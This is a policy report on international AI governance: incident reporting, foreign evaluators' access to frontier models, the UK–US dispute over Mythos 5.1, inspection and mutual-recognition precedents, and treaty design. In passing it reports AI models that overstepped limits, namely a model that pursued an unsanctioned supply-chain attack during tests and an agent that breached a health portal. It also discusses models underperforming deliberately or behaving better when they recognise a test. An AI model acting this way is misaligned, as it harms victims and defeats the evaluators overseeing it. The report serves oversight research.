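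The separate AI dialogue was apparently due after the summit. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said on 24 November that it was planned for that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December. The known results of the November exchange are therefore a spoken understanding on military AI and a promise of guardrails, and neither specifies when an official should send a report.

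*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". To prevent one, each government needs to know what its own companies' AI systems have done. Lee and Hedlin argue, in Delo's version of their column, that neither government now receives this information. The White House's accord on superintelligence commits companies to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require companies to notify regulators. The Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator.

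The Chinese government can already compel reports, but many of the experts who could interpret them work at private research institutes, which have no power to inspect a company's most advanced models or its internal logs. Lee and Hedlin suggest that China's internet regulator set the reporting rules while technical bodies develop the tests. They add that Chinese companies often release their models openly and then see much less of how people use or alter them. Even under a strict reporting duty, Chinese developers would therefore miss some incidents.

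Their argument is persuasive for accidents inside a company. It applies less to attacks that a government's own intelligence services detect, since the government could report those through the channel today. But governments will often want to keep such intelligence secret, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

### What made states report

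States reported most readily when the news would get out anyway and when reporting brought them something useful. A crash is visible, and the investigating country gains expert help. The Soviet and American navies already knew about most of their encounters, and their meetings gave each a chance to change the other's behaviour. Governments were least willing to report when they expected blame or economic loss and could still hope to keep the event quiet, as with the ruthenium release. The 24-hour limit in the health regulations did not overcome this reluctance, so a short deadline for AI incidents will probably achieve little by itself.

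Some of the useful features worked between only two states. The US and the Soviet Union met regularly, communicated directly and exchanged complaints without any wider treaty. The US and China could do the same for AI.

Wide membership was more important when nobody could predict which country would need the warning. WHO could ask China to verify an outbreak because China had accepted the regulations. Airworthiness information can reach every country where an aircraft is registered because nearly all states belong to the same system. Even a well-functioning US–China channel would not have carried a warning to Australia about its portal, and Australia would have had little reason before June to negotiate an agreement about OpenAI's internal agents.

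These needs conflict, because a report sent to every government can't contain much that a company or its home state wants to keep secret. States could resolve this by sending two kinds of report. A brief notice would go to any state that may be affected, through a register of contacts that any state can join. The technical details would go only to states that have promised to protect them and not to use a company's own prompt report to punish it. The register could begin as a non-binding arrangement, since a government gives up very little by naming an official as its contact.

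## Giving foreign evaluators access to AI models

An incident report reaches another government only after something has gone wrong or nearly done so. A government whose own experts test a model before release may find dangers before they cause an incident, without relying on the developer's account. But "access" can mean a week of typing questions into a model or months of studying its internal workings, and an agreement that doesn't specify the type of access may give testers very little.

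### What each level of access reveals

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to evaluate it.

| Form of access | What a tester can find | Cost or risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
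| Ordinary queries | Obvious dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Small, because customers will soon be able to do the same |
| Queries with safeguards off | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and of how much protection the safeguards add | A dishonest tester could use the model for an attack |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer | Whether a poor answer reflects inability or a refusal to help, and signs of dangerous reasoning | Rivals could train their own models on leaked traces |
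| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's examples) and output probabilities | Hidden abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and more precise estimates from fewer attempts | Leaked methods would help attackers, and the probabilities can reveal the model's size and design |
| Full access to the model's internal workings | Dangerous behaviour that queries miss entirely, perhaps including deliberate underperformance | A tester might reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights |
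| Internal records | Gaps in the developer's own tests, and whether its safety claims hold up | Leaks could expose training methods and unrepaired weaknesses |
| More time before release | Problems that need purpose-built tests or repeated runs | A later release, and staff to supervise the testers |

Charnock and colleagues don't list a separate drawback for sharing reasoning traces. The drawback in the table is based on OpenAI, which in 2024 cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the traces from users.

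Testers can learn much more about a model when its safeguards are off. If a public model refuses a question about growing a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether the model could have answered it. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, will try to answer, and a biologist can then judge how useful the answer is. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the model doesn't show when asked. With access to output probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word, a tester needs fewer repeated questions to estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer.

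Even full access doesn't require handing over a copy of the weights. Evaluators can examine the model through an interface while it stays on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. However, the evidence for full access comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with full access.

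Testers often have too little time to use the access they get. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can't design new tests or read thousands of pages of internal records. Over a longer period, though, the developer may change the model so much that the tested version differs from the one it releases.

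The paper combines these elements into three access levels. The first provides queries with safeguards off, reasoning traces, basic records and 20 business days. The second adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and more detailed records, and the third adds full access to the model's workings. The team believes companies could offer the second level now, though it bases this on public information about what they already provide. The levels would still be useful in an agreement, because a clause could name one instead of promising "appropriate" access.

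### When the tester works for a foreign government

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can control most of the risks with methods from other industries. Accounts can expire when the test ends, logs can record what each tester did, and staff can escort visitors through rooms where they may read documents but not copy them. These methods would also work for a foreign institute.

Non-disclosure agreements would work less well with foreign governments than with private evaluators, because a company can sue a private evaluator that breaks one, but a foreign government may have immunity. The home state would therefore have to rely on a clause in its agreement with the other government that keeps test results confidential.

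Deep access can also endanger people outside the test. In October 2026, AISI published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. The attack was apparently the attempt to plant malicious code during the institute's tests in July. A home state could reasonably ask a foreign institute to show that it can contain a model before receiving one without safeguards.

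### Three routes to access

Most outside testing depends on voluntary agreements between developers and institutes, which is how AISI gets its models. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised a new British biosecurity laboratory trusted access to their models, though to build defences rather than for evaluation. An institute cannot compel access under a voluntary agreement, so the developer chooses the model, the level of access and the dates, and can refuse access next time.

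The US government's agreements with its own companies are also formally voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access. OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their existing agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By August the White House wanted access to the most powerful models 30 days before release, Semafor reported. It did not publish the framework behind this request, and AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* notes that only the participating companies would learn the details.

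A White House official described participation as voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* contrasts this with the administration's earlier decision to block two Anthropic models. A company has good reason to accept a request from a government that can block its models, but a foreign institute has no comparable power.

An agreement between governments can give an institute the right to test a developer's models only if the developer's home state is a party and has a law that makes the developer comply. Britain and Australia signed an AI security pact in May 2026. ADS Group's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* names the signatories as Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister. *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), from Britain's technology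 department, DSIT, stresses sharing best practice through partnerships and an international network of institutes. Such sharing may make both countries better at testing, but the pact cannot oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to give anyone access, because neither government has authority over an American company's unreleased models.

The British and American governments signed a non-binding memorandum on AI testing in April 2024. Their AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release that year.

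The third route is market law, under which the European Commission has the strongest power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

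The Commission's power applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, so the Commission would normally have to wait for release. The Code of Practice covers the period before release, but only for developers that signed it, and they choose their own evaluators. Neither text gives countries outside the EU a right to test models.

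A foreign developer can also avoid the Commission's power by staying out of the European market, and its government can force it to stay out. If US law prohibited a company from giving foreign testers access to a model already on sale in Europe, the company would have to break US or EU law or withdraw the model from the European market.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

In April 2026, AISI tested an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that this attracted interest from other countries. The June US directive shut foreign nationals out of Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for several weeks. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that White House adviser David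 Sacks said Anthropic had not cooperated in fixing a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the seriousness of the flaw.

Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By August, British officials had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to such models would mean, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times.

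Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to approved American organisations. AISI did not get access, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Some British officials suspected that the US government had requested the exclusion, but had no confirmation.

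On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the official as saying the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

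The American reason deserves some weight. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in the systems of American hospitals and power companies, which need time to fix them before more people have the model. This would justify testing in the US first and giving AISI access after a short delay. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, mentioned the test in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Either the US had already reviewed Astra, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

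On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) also carried the story, noting that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately commented. The next day Narayan announced that Britain had been working with the US "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

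Some later accounts go further than the evidence supports. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, and Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes the request as an order.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The White House asked the companies to withhold models | Politico's two unnamed sources, and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
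| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Nobody on the record. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and Anthropic declined to comment. |
| The US reversed its decision | The Telegraph, then Narayan, who announced continued access |
| Lobbying by Narayan led to the reversal | The Telegraph alone. Narayan himself credited a summit with King Charles III for helping the talks along. |
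| The restored access includes Google DeepMind's models | The Telegraph alone |
| AISI has since tested Mythos 5.1 | Unconfirmed. Narayan referred only to "the latest generation of models". |

Britain responded by announcing an extra £120 million for AISI on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for testers and equipment, but the institute already had both in September and still did not receive the model.

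### Whether an agreement would have kept access open

The 2024 memorandum did not prevent the American request. A binding clause between the two countries might have done more, depending on its wording. The access clause in the illustrative text for two states promises testing before release on equal terms. If the two countries had adopted it, the US could still have argued that it had not broken the promise, either because a launch to selected American organisations was not yet a "release" or because Britain would receive equal terms later.

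American negotiators would almost certainly have insisted on a national security exception as well, and the White House's stated reason would have fallen within it. A clause with such a broad exception would have left Britain in roughly the same position.

The clause would therefore need to regulate delay. It could define release as the first use by anyone outside the developer and its government's testers. The home state could test first and postpone foreign testing for, say, ten working days if it gave its reasons in writing. During that time, British staff could begin work at an American site under American supervision. The US might accept this because it would still have time to repair its own systems. The clause would also have to exempt the institute's testers from restrictions on foreign nationals like those imposed in June. Congress would probably have to require developers to cooperate.

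Legal enforcement would have been of little use, because few international tribunals could have appointed their judges in the 18 days between Politico's report and Britain's announcement that it had regained access. By then, American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks. A rule agreed in advance might have prevented the gap.

A global treaty would have faced the same demand for a security exception, and from more governments. It would also have made the Americans more reluctant, because giving every member's institute the right to test would have given it to China's. A treaty could avoid this by giving the right to an international team instead, as the MIRI draft does, but the US would still have to trust that team with models it hesitated to show one of its closest allies.

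The bilateral route does disadvantage other countries. Britain regained its own access, but Australia, whose health portal an OpenAI agent had breached in June, gained nothing from the reversal. Other countries would depend on Britain to share its findings and on their own regulators to accept them.

### Inspections of chemical and biological weapons

States have accepted foreign inspectors in sensitive places before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague routinely visit declared military and industrial sites. They have carried out thousands of industrial inspections, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared.

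The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host state may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, shut down computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors pick at random. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons. A state can therefore protect trade secrets without turning inspectors away. An agreement on AI testing could copy managed access more directly than any other part of the convention.

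Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may not refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), taken within 12 hours, can stop the inspection. No state has ever requested one. When Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, it instead invited OPCW experts to analyse samples in Britain. A challenge amounts to a public accusation, the accused state may retaliate with its own, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the state that requested it. The power may still deter cheating, but the fact that no state has used it suggests that an AI agreement should make testing routine for every frontier model, so that a request for access does not imply suspicion.

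The 1998 American law that put the convention into effect is an awkward precedent. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. Congress also banned inspectors from sending samples collected in the US to foreign laboratories. So even after the US joined a strict global treaty, its president had the power to do something very similar to what the White House did to AISI.

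The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the US rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. The US argued that the measures would not reliably detect cheating, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and that inspections would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

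A smaller group had already failed at a similar task. In 1992 the US, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites after Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run an illegal weapons programme. They visited several civilian facilities in 1993 and 1994, but could not agree on rules for visiting military ones, and the process lapsed. It had started quickly because it had only three members and no treaty, but this did not make the parties more willing to open the sites that mattered most.

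### Where software differs

Chemical inspectors can compare a sample with a list of banned substances and usually get a clear answer. AI evaluators have no such list, and a model can pass a test because the tester asked the wrong question. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. In this respect, evaluating AI is more like biological inspection than chemical inspection, and the American objection of 2001 applies to it.

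Inspecting an AI model also gives away more than inspecting a chemical plant. A visitor to a pesticide factory gains neither the factory nor much knowledge that would help in a war. A tester with a model's weights has the whole product, and one who can only query the model may still use it to find unrepaired flaws in other countries' computer systems. This is why the US cares so much about which governments receive a model first, though order is not a concern in chemical plant inspections.

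A developer can also alter a model overnight, whereas a chemical plant takes years to build, so a test result may soon apply only to an old version. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights can show whether the released version is the one that evaluators tested, but not whether changes have made the model more dangerous. The developer would therefore have to notify the institute of significant changes and let it test again.

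AI models are in one respect easier to inspect than chemical plants. A chemical inspector has to be on site, where covering a machine may hide evidence. An AI tester can work from another country while the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can switch off the safeguards without revealing how it built the model. The home state can watch every query and end the session if a tester oversteps. Governments could probably arrange this with existing tools for the first two of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. Full access to a model's workings would best be tried first at a site in the home state, between two governments that already exchange classified information.

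## Accepting test results from another country

Even if Britain and a few other countries secure regular access to unreleased models, most governments will never test one themselves, because they lack the staff or no developer will give them access. They can still benefit from other countries' tests through mutual recognition, which is a promise to accept tests done or certificates issued under another member's system.

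Recognition also spares developers repeated testing. If ten institutes tested a model one after another, each for the EU Code of Practice's 20 business days, they would need more than nine months, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Testing in parallel would be quicker, but ten organisations would be using a model without its safeguards at the same time, and an intruder would need to break into only one of them.

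### What recognition requires

A government that relies on a foreign test needs to know exactly what the testers did, so members of an agreement need a common test method. They also need competent laboratories, because two teams can follow the same instructions with different skill. Someone has to check those laboratories regularly. Governments will also want the right to refuse a result they have good reason to doubt.

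The example agreement between State A and State B covers the method and the right to refuse, but not checks on the laboratories. Two institutes that work together every week could perhaps manage without them, but a larger group would need them. Governments have for decades run recognition systems with all four elements for chemicals and the security of computer products.

### Chemical safety tests

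A company selling a pesticide in 20 countries could once expect some national regulators to ask for separate toxicity studies. In 1981 the OECD Council adopted a decision, binding on members, to stop this duplication. Under the resulting system, Mutual Acceptance of Data, participating countries must accept safety data from one another, provided the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice.

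The guidelines set the method for each kind of test. The principles cover how a laboratory is run, which according to the OECD includes the layout of storage areas, equipment calibration, animal handling and the archiving of results. In the 1970s, US officials found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large American laboratory, had faked safety studies. The US then wrote rules for laboratories, and the OECD based its principles on them.

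A second binding decision, made in 1989, requires each member to have an authority that inspects laboratories and audits their studies. Inspectors from other countries evaluate these authorities about once a decade. A regulator in Japan can therefore rely on the Spanish authority's inspections instead of visiting a laboratory in Spain itself. If the regulator doubts a particular study, it can ask the Spanish authority to investigate.

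Members promise to accept the data, but they draw their own conclusions from it. One government may ban a chemical while another allows it based on the same study. This freedom is probably a large part of why governments have tolerated a binding duty for so long. An AI agreement should do the same, so that A would accept the scores and logs from B's institute but decide for itself whether the model is safe to release.

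Countries outside the OECD can join under a third decision, from 1997. They begin as provisional adherents and become full ones once their system for monitoring laboratories passes an OECD evaluation. According to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, seven had become full adherents by 2020: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Full adherence is open to any country that meets this technical condition, but after almost 40 years the system still didn't cover the whole world. China, the world's largest chemical producer, was not a full adherent.

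The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that all the organisation's work on chemicals saves more than €309 million a year, although the OECD's web page on non-members credits the whole amount to Mutual Acceptance of Data. An OECD report from 2010 put the net savings at about €177 million. These are the OECD's estimates of its own usefulness, so they deserve some caution, but avoiding repeat animal studies plausibly saves a lot of money.

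### Security certificates for computer products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Five countries (Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates. About 30 countries now belong to the resulting Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but China and Russia do not.

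Common Criteria India's *International Partners* describes two kinds of member in the arrangement. Authorising participants issue certificates, and consuming participants only agree to recognise them. Cyprus joined as a consumer in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Britain, one of the five founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and is now a consumer too. Most states would need a role like the consumer's in an AI agreement.

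Private laboratories usually do the testing. A national body supervises them and issues the certificates, and experts from other members periodically check that body's work. A member can decline to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with its law, particularly for products that protect classified information. Unlike the OECD's decisions, the arrangement is expressly non-binding, which suggests that recognition depends more on members' confidence in one another's laboratories than on legal force.

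Under the May 2000 version of the agreement, members recognised certificates only up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. The level describes how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not what the product was supposed to withstand. A manufacturer could write its own list of security claims, so two firewalls certified at the same level might have passed quite different tests.

The members replaced this version in September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, the members now fully recognise certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a common set of requirements for one class of product. Without such a profile, they generally recognise certificates only up to the second level. The *Vision Statement* of the Common Criteria Management Committee, the members' governing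 committee, called for results that were "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective", and said recognition should be based on a level that everyone could achieve.

The members thus narrowed recognition to tests that their laboratories could do in the same way. SOG-IS, a European group, could promise more because it had fewer members. It continued to recognise certificates at the fourth level, and at higher levels for a few products, such as smart cards, where its laboratories had worked together closely. But even this group judged products that had written specifications, which AI models do not have.

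### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a common laboratory system for AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has published three joint exercises, all meant mainly to compare methods rather than to judge the models.

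| Exercise | What the members tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
| February 2025, multilingual part | Two open-weight models on harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
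| July 2025 | AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and on cybersecurity tasks | Mainly Singapore for fraud and leaks; the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU AI Office for cybersecurity |

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, in the first exercise, three institutes gave one model the same mathematics problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points, even though the problems have definite answers. The teams shared code and logs and traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%. A government that had received only Singapore's first score could not have spotted the fault.

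Nobody had made a mistake on the reading comprehension test, but the scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. This kind of difference is harder to remove than one caused by a mistake. If the members standardise on simple instructions, their results will match but may understate what a model can do for someone who tries harder.

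In the second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), another AI model marked the answers and people checked the marks. The two disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. Most often, they disagreed because the tested model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the AI judge counted the warning as enough.

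Human annotators also disagreed about whether one model's description of ways to disable copyright protection was detailed enough to act on. The French annotator thought it was, and the English annotator did not. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt asking for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violation under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Countries should therefore start by accepting results from tests whose outcome doesn't depend on national law, such as tests of whether a model can break into a computer.

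The third exercise shows that even those tests can go wrong. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the two agents in the cybersecurity part ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those failures may reflect the equipment more than the agents' ability. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one agent's accuracy and hardly affected the other's, so a single fixed setting would have favoured one of them. In the part on fraud and leaks, the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time.

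The members didn't share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada had no documented runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member. If governments accepted the leading institutes' results without further checks, countries where these languages are spoken would be relying on the least reliable results.

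The network is still active in late 2026, though it has published guidance more recently than joint tests. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and keep records. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that guidance on agents will be a particular focus next.

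The document could become the common method that recognition needs, but it is advice and doesn't commit members to accept one another's results. Adan and colleagues, writing in November, found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The United States did not take part in the July exercise, though the network still listed it as a member a year later. The members have therefore published no comparison of their results on the agents that now worry governments most.

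### The software around a model

Test software matters even more when a model works as an agent. The tester has to connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it tasks, tools and memory, and carries out its actions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that an agent's capability can lie in this software as much as in the model. Repeated attempts and longer reasoning can also bring out more ability without further training.

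If one institute tested a model's hacking ability with a plain harness and another used the developer's best tools, they could report very different scores without either making a mistake. A third country would then not know whether the model was dangerous. Testing every model with the same plain harness would allow a fairer comparison between companies, but a government worried about misuse would care more about the higher score, since an attacker will use whatever software works best. An agreement should therefore require testers to name the harness with every score and to use at least one that the developer has tuned for the model.

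### New versions and models that recognise a test

A score also applies to only one version of a model. Common Criteria certificates have the same limit, since each covers a named version of a product. When the manufacturer changes the product, the certifying body decides whether the change is small enough to keep the certificate or whether a laboratory must test again. AI institutes could adopt this procedure, but they would find it harder to judge which changes are small, because a little further training may remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon while leaving most of its behaviour unchanged.

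Models that recognise a test cause a different problem, which repeating the test abroad does not solve. If a model behaves well whenever it notices the standard test, two laboratories that follow the same method will reach the same wrong conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Chinese companies and research institutes. It calls behaviour that undermines human control "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice", and asks for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

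Testers can make this less likely by keeping their tests secret, which also stops developers from training on the answers. The US government's testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, has a new set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models learn tests that circulate widely, so governments need tests that are new to the models. Publishing every AI test would gradually spoil them, whereas the OECD can publish its chemical guidelines because a substance irritates skin to the same degree whether or not the manufacturer has read the method.

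A recognition agreement needs a common method, however, and governments will hesitate to accept results from questions they can't read. As a compromise, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and successful ways around safeguards. A few institutes could also show each other the questions in confidence. That would not work among 150 governments, because some would have close ties to developers and a single leak would compromise the questions.

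### Whether recognition can work worldwide

Worldwide recognition of a finding that a model is safe enough is not realistic yet. Such a finding depends on the tester's skill, the harness, the secrecy of the questions and whether the model noticed the test, and another government can't check any of these from a score. The first group to accept each other's findings should therefore be small. The obvious candidates are institutes that have already run the same tests and compared logs, such as those of Britain, Singapore and Australia, together with the EU AI Office. At least one of them would need access to the model before release, which depends on the developer and its home state. They could begin with a memorandum covering a single type of test, such as cyberattacks, and regularly rerun a sample of each other's tests to check the results.

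The group could practise on open-weight models, as the network mostly has, without asking any government for permission, and could use these exercises to train institutes that have not yet run models. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access and to lead at least one part of an exercise. That is reasonable for open-weight models and for tests in a participant's own languages, but giving every participant direct access to unreleased models with their safeguards off would bring back the security risk that recognition is supposed to reduce.

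Governments can more readily accept another country's finding that a model is dangerous than a finding that it is safe. If an institute has logs of a model breaking into a realistic test network without help, the result holds even if a better tester could have got more out of the model. Other governments may still disagree about how much the model would help a real attacker, but they have reason to take precautions before repeating the test. Institutes could send such findings to any state through the shared repository that the Paris signatories have promised, including the model's version and the harness but leaving out the details of the attack.

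## Who joins, how much they promise and whether they comply

The institutes most likely to accept one another's findings are few and already similar. Many political scientists argue more broadly that states promise less as more of them join an agreement. If they are right, a global treaty on reporting or access would probably be weak however skilled its drafters were. Otherwise, the members of a small agreement may be giving up coverage without getting stronger commitments in return.

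### Does wide membership make promises shallow?

A good compliance record may only mean that states' treaties require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, in reply to researchers who had noticed that states keep most of their treaty promises with little threat of punishment and had concluded that treaties rarely need enforcement. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, despite 75% fewer rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. Her orchestras may have switched to easier music, and states also choose what to attempt.

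A simple model of tariffs shows why harder promises need more enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even if the punishment is permanent, the two states cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

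Downs and colleagues suggested that states might admit only countries that would rarely need to break the rules. The members could then set a higher standard and enforce it. But they wrote that "we do not know" whether states must choose between wide membership and demanding commitments.

They were more confident in 1998, when they published a model in which members vote on one policy for the whole group. Gilligan (2004), in *Is there a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the model with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. If all eleven join, majority voting produces the policy the sixth state prefers. If only the five most willing join, it produces the policy the third state prefers, and the members cut much more. On this view, states should start with a small group and admit others as they become willing to meet its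 standard.

Gilligan replies that the trade-off depends on making every member adopt the same policy. If two states want to clean up a shared sea and a third is reluctant, the third wants a lighter duty for itself and gains nothing from letting the other two pollute more. In his example of five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth would emit 2.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
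|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three other low emitters | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The three other low emitters cut more when the fifth state joins, because its concession makes the treaty more valuable to them. In this example, the treaty with more members also has deeper cuts.

However, the fifth state would prefer to stay outside and benefit from the others' cuts. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it, which he admits is a limitation. Treaties among many states usually take effect once enough of them have ratified, so a state can often wait for the others to act.

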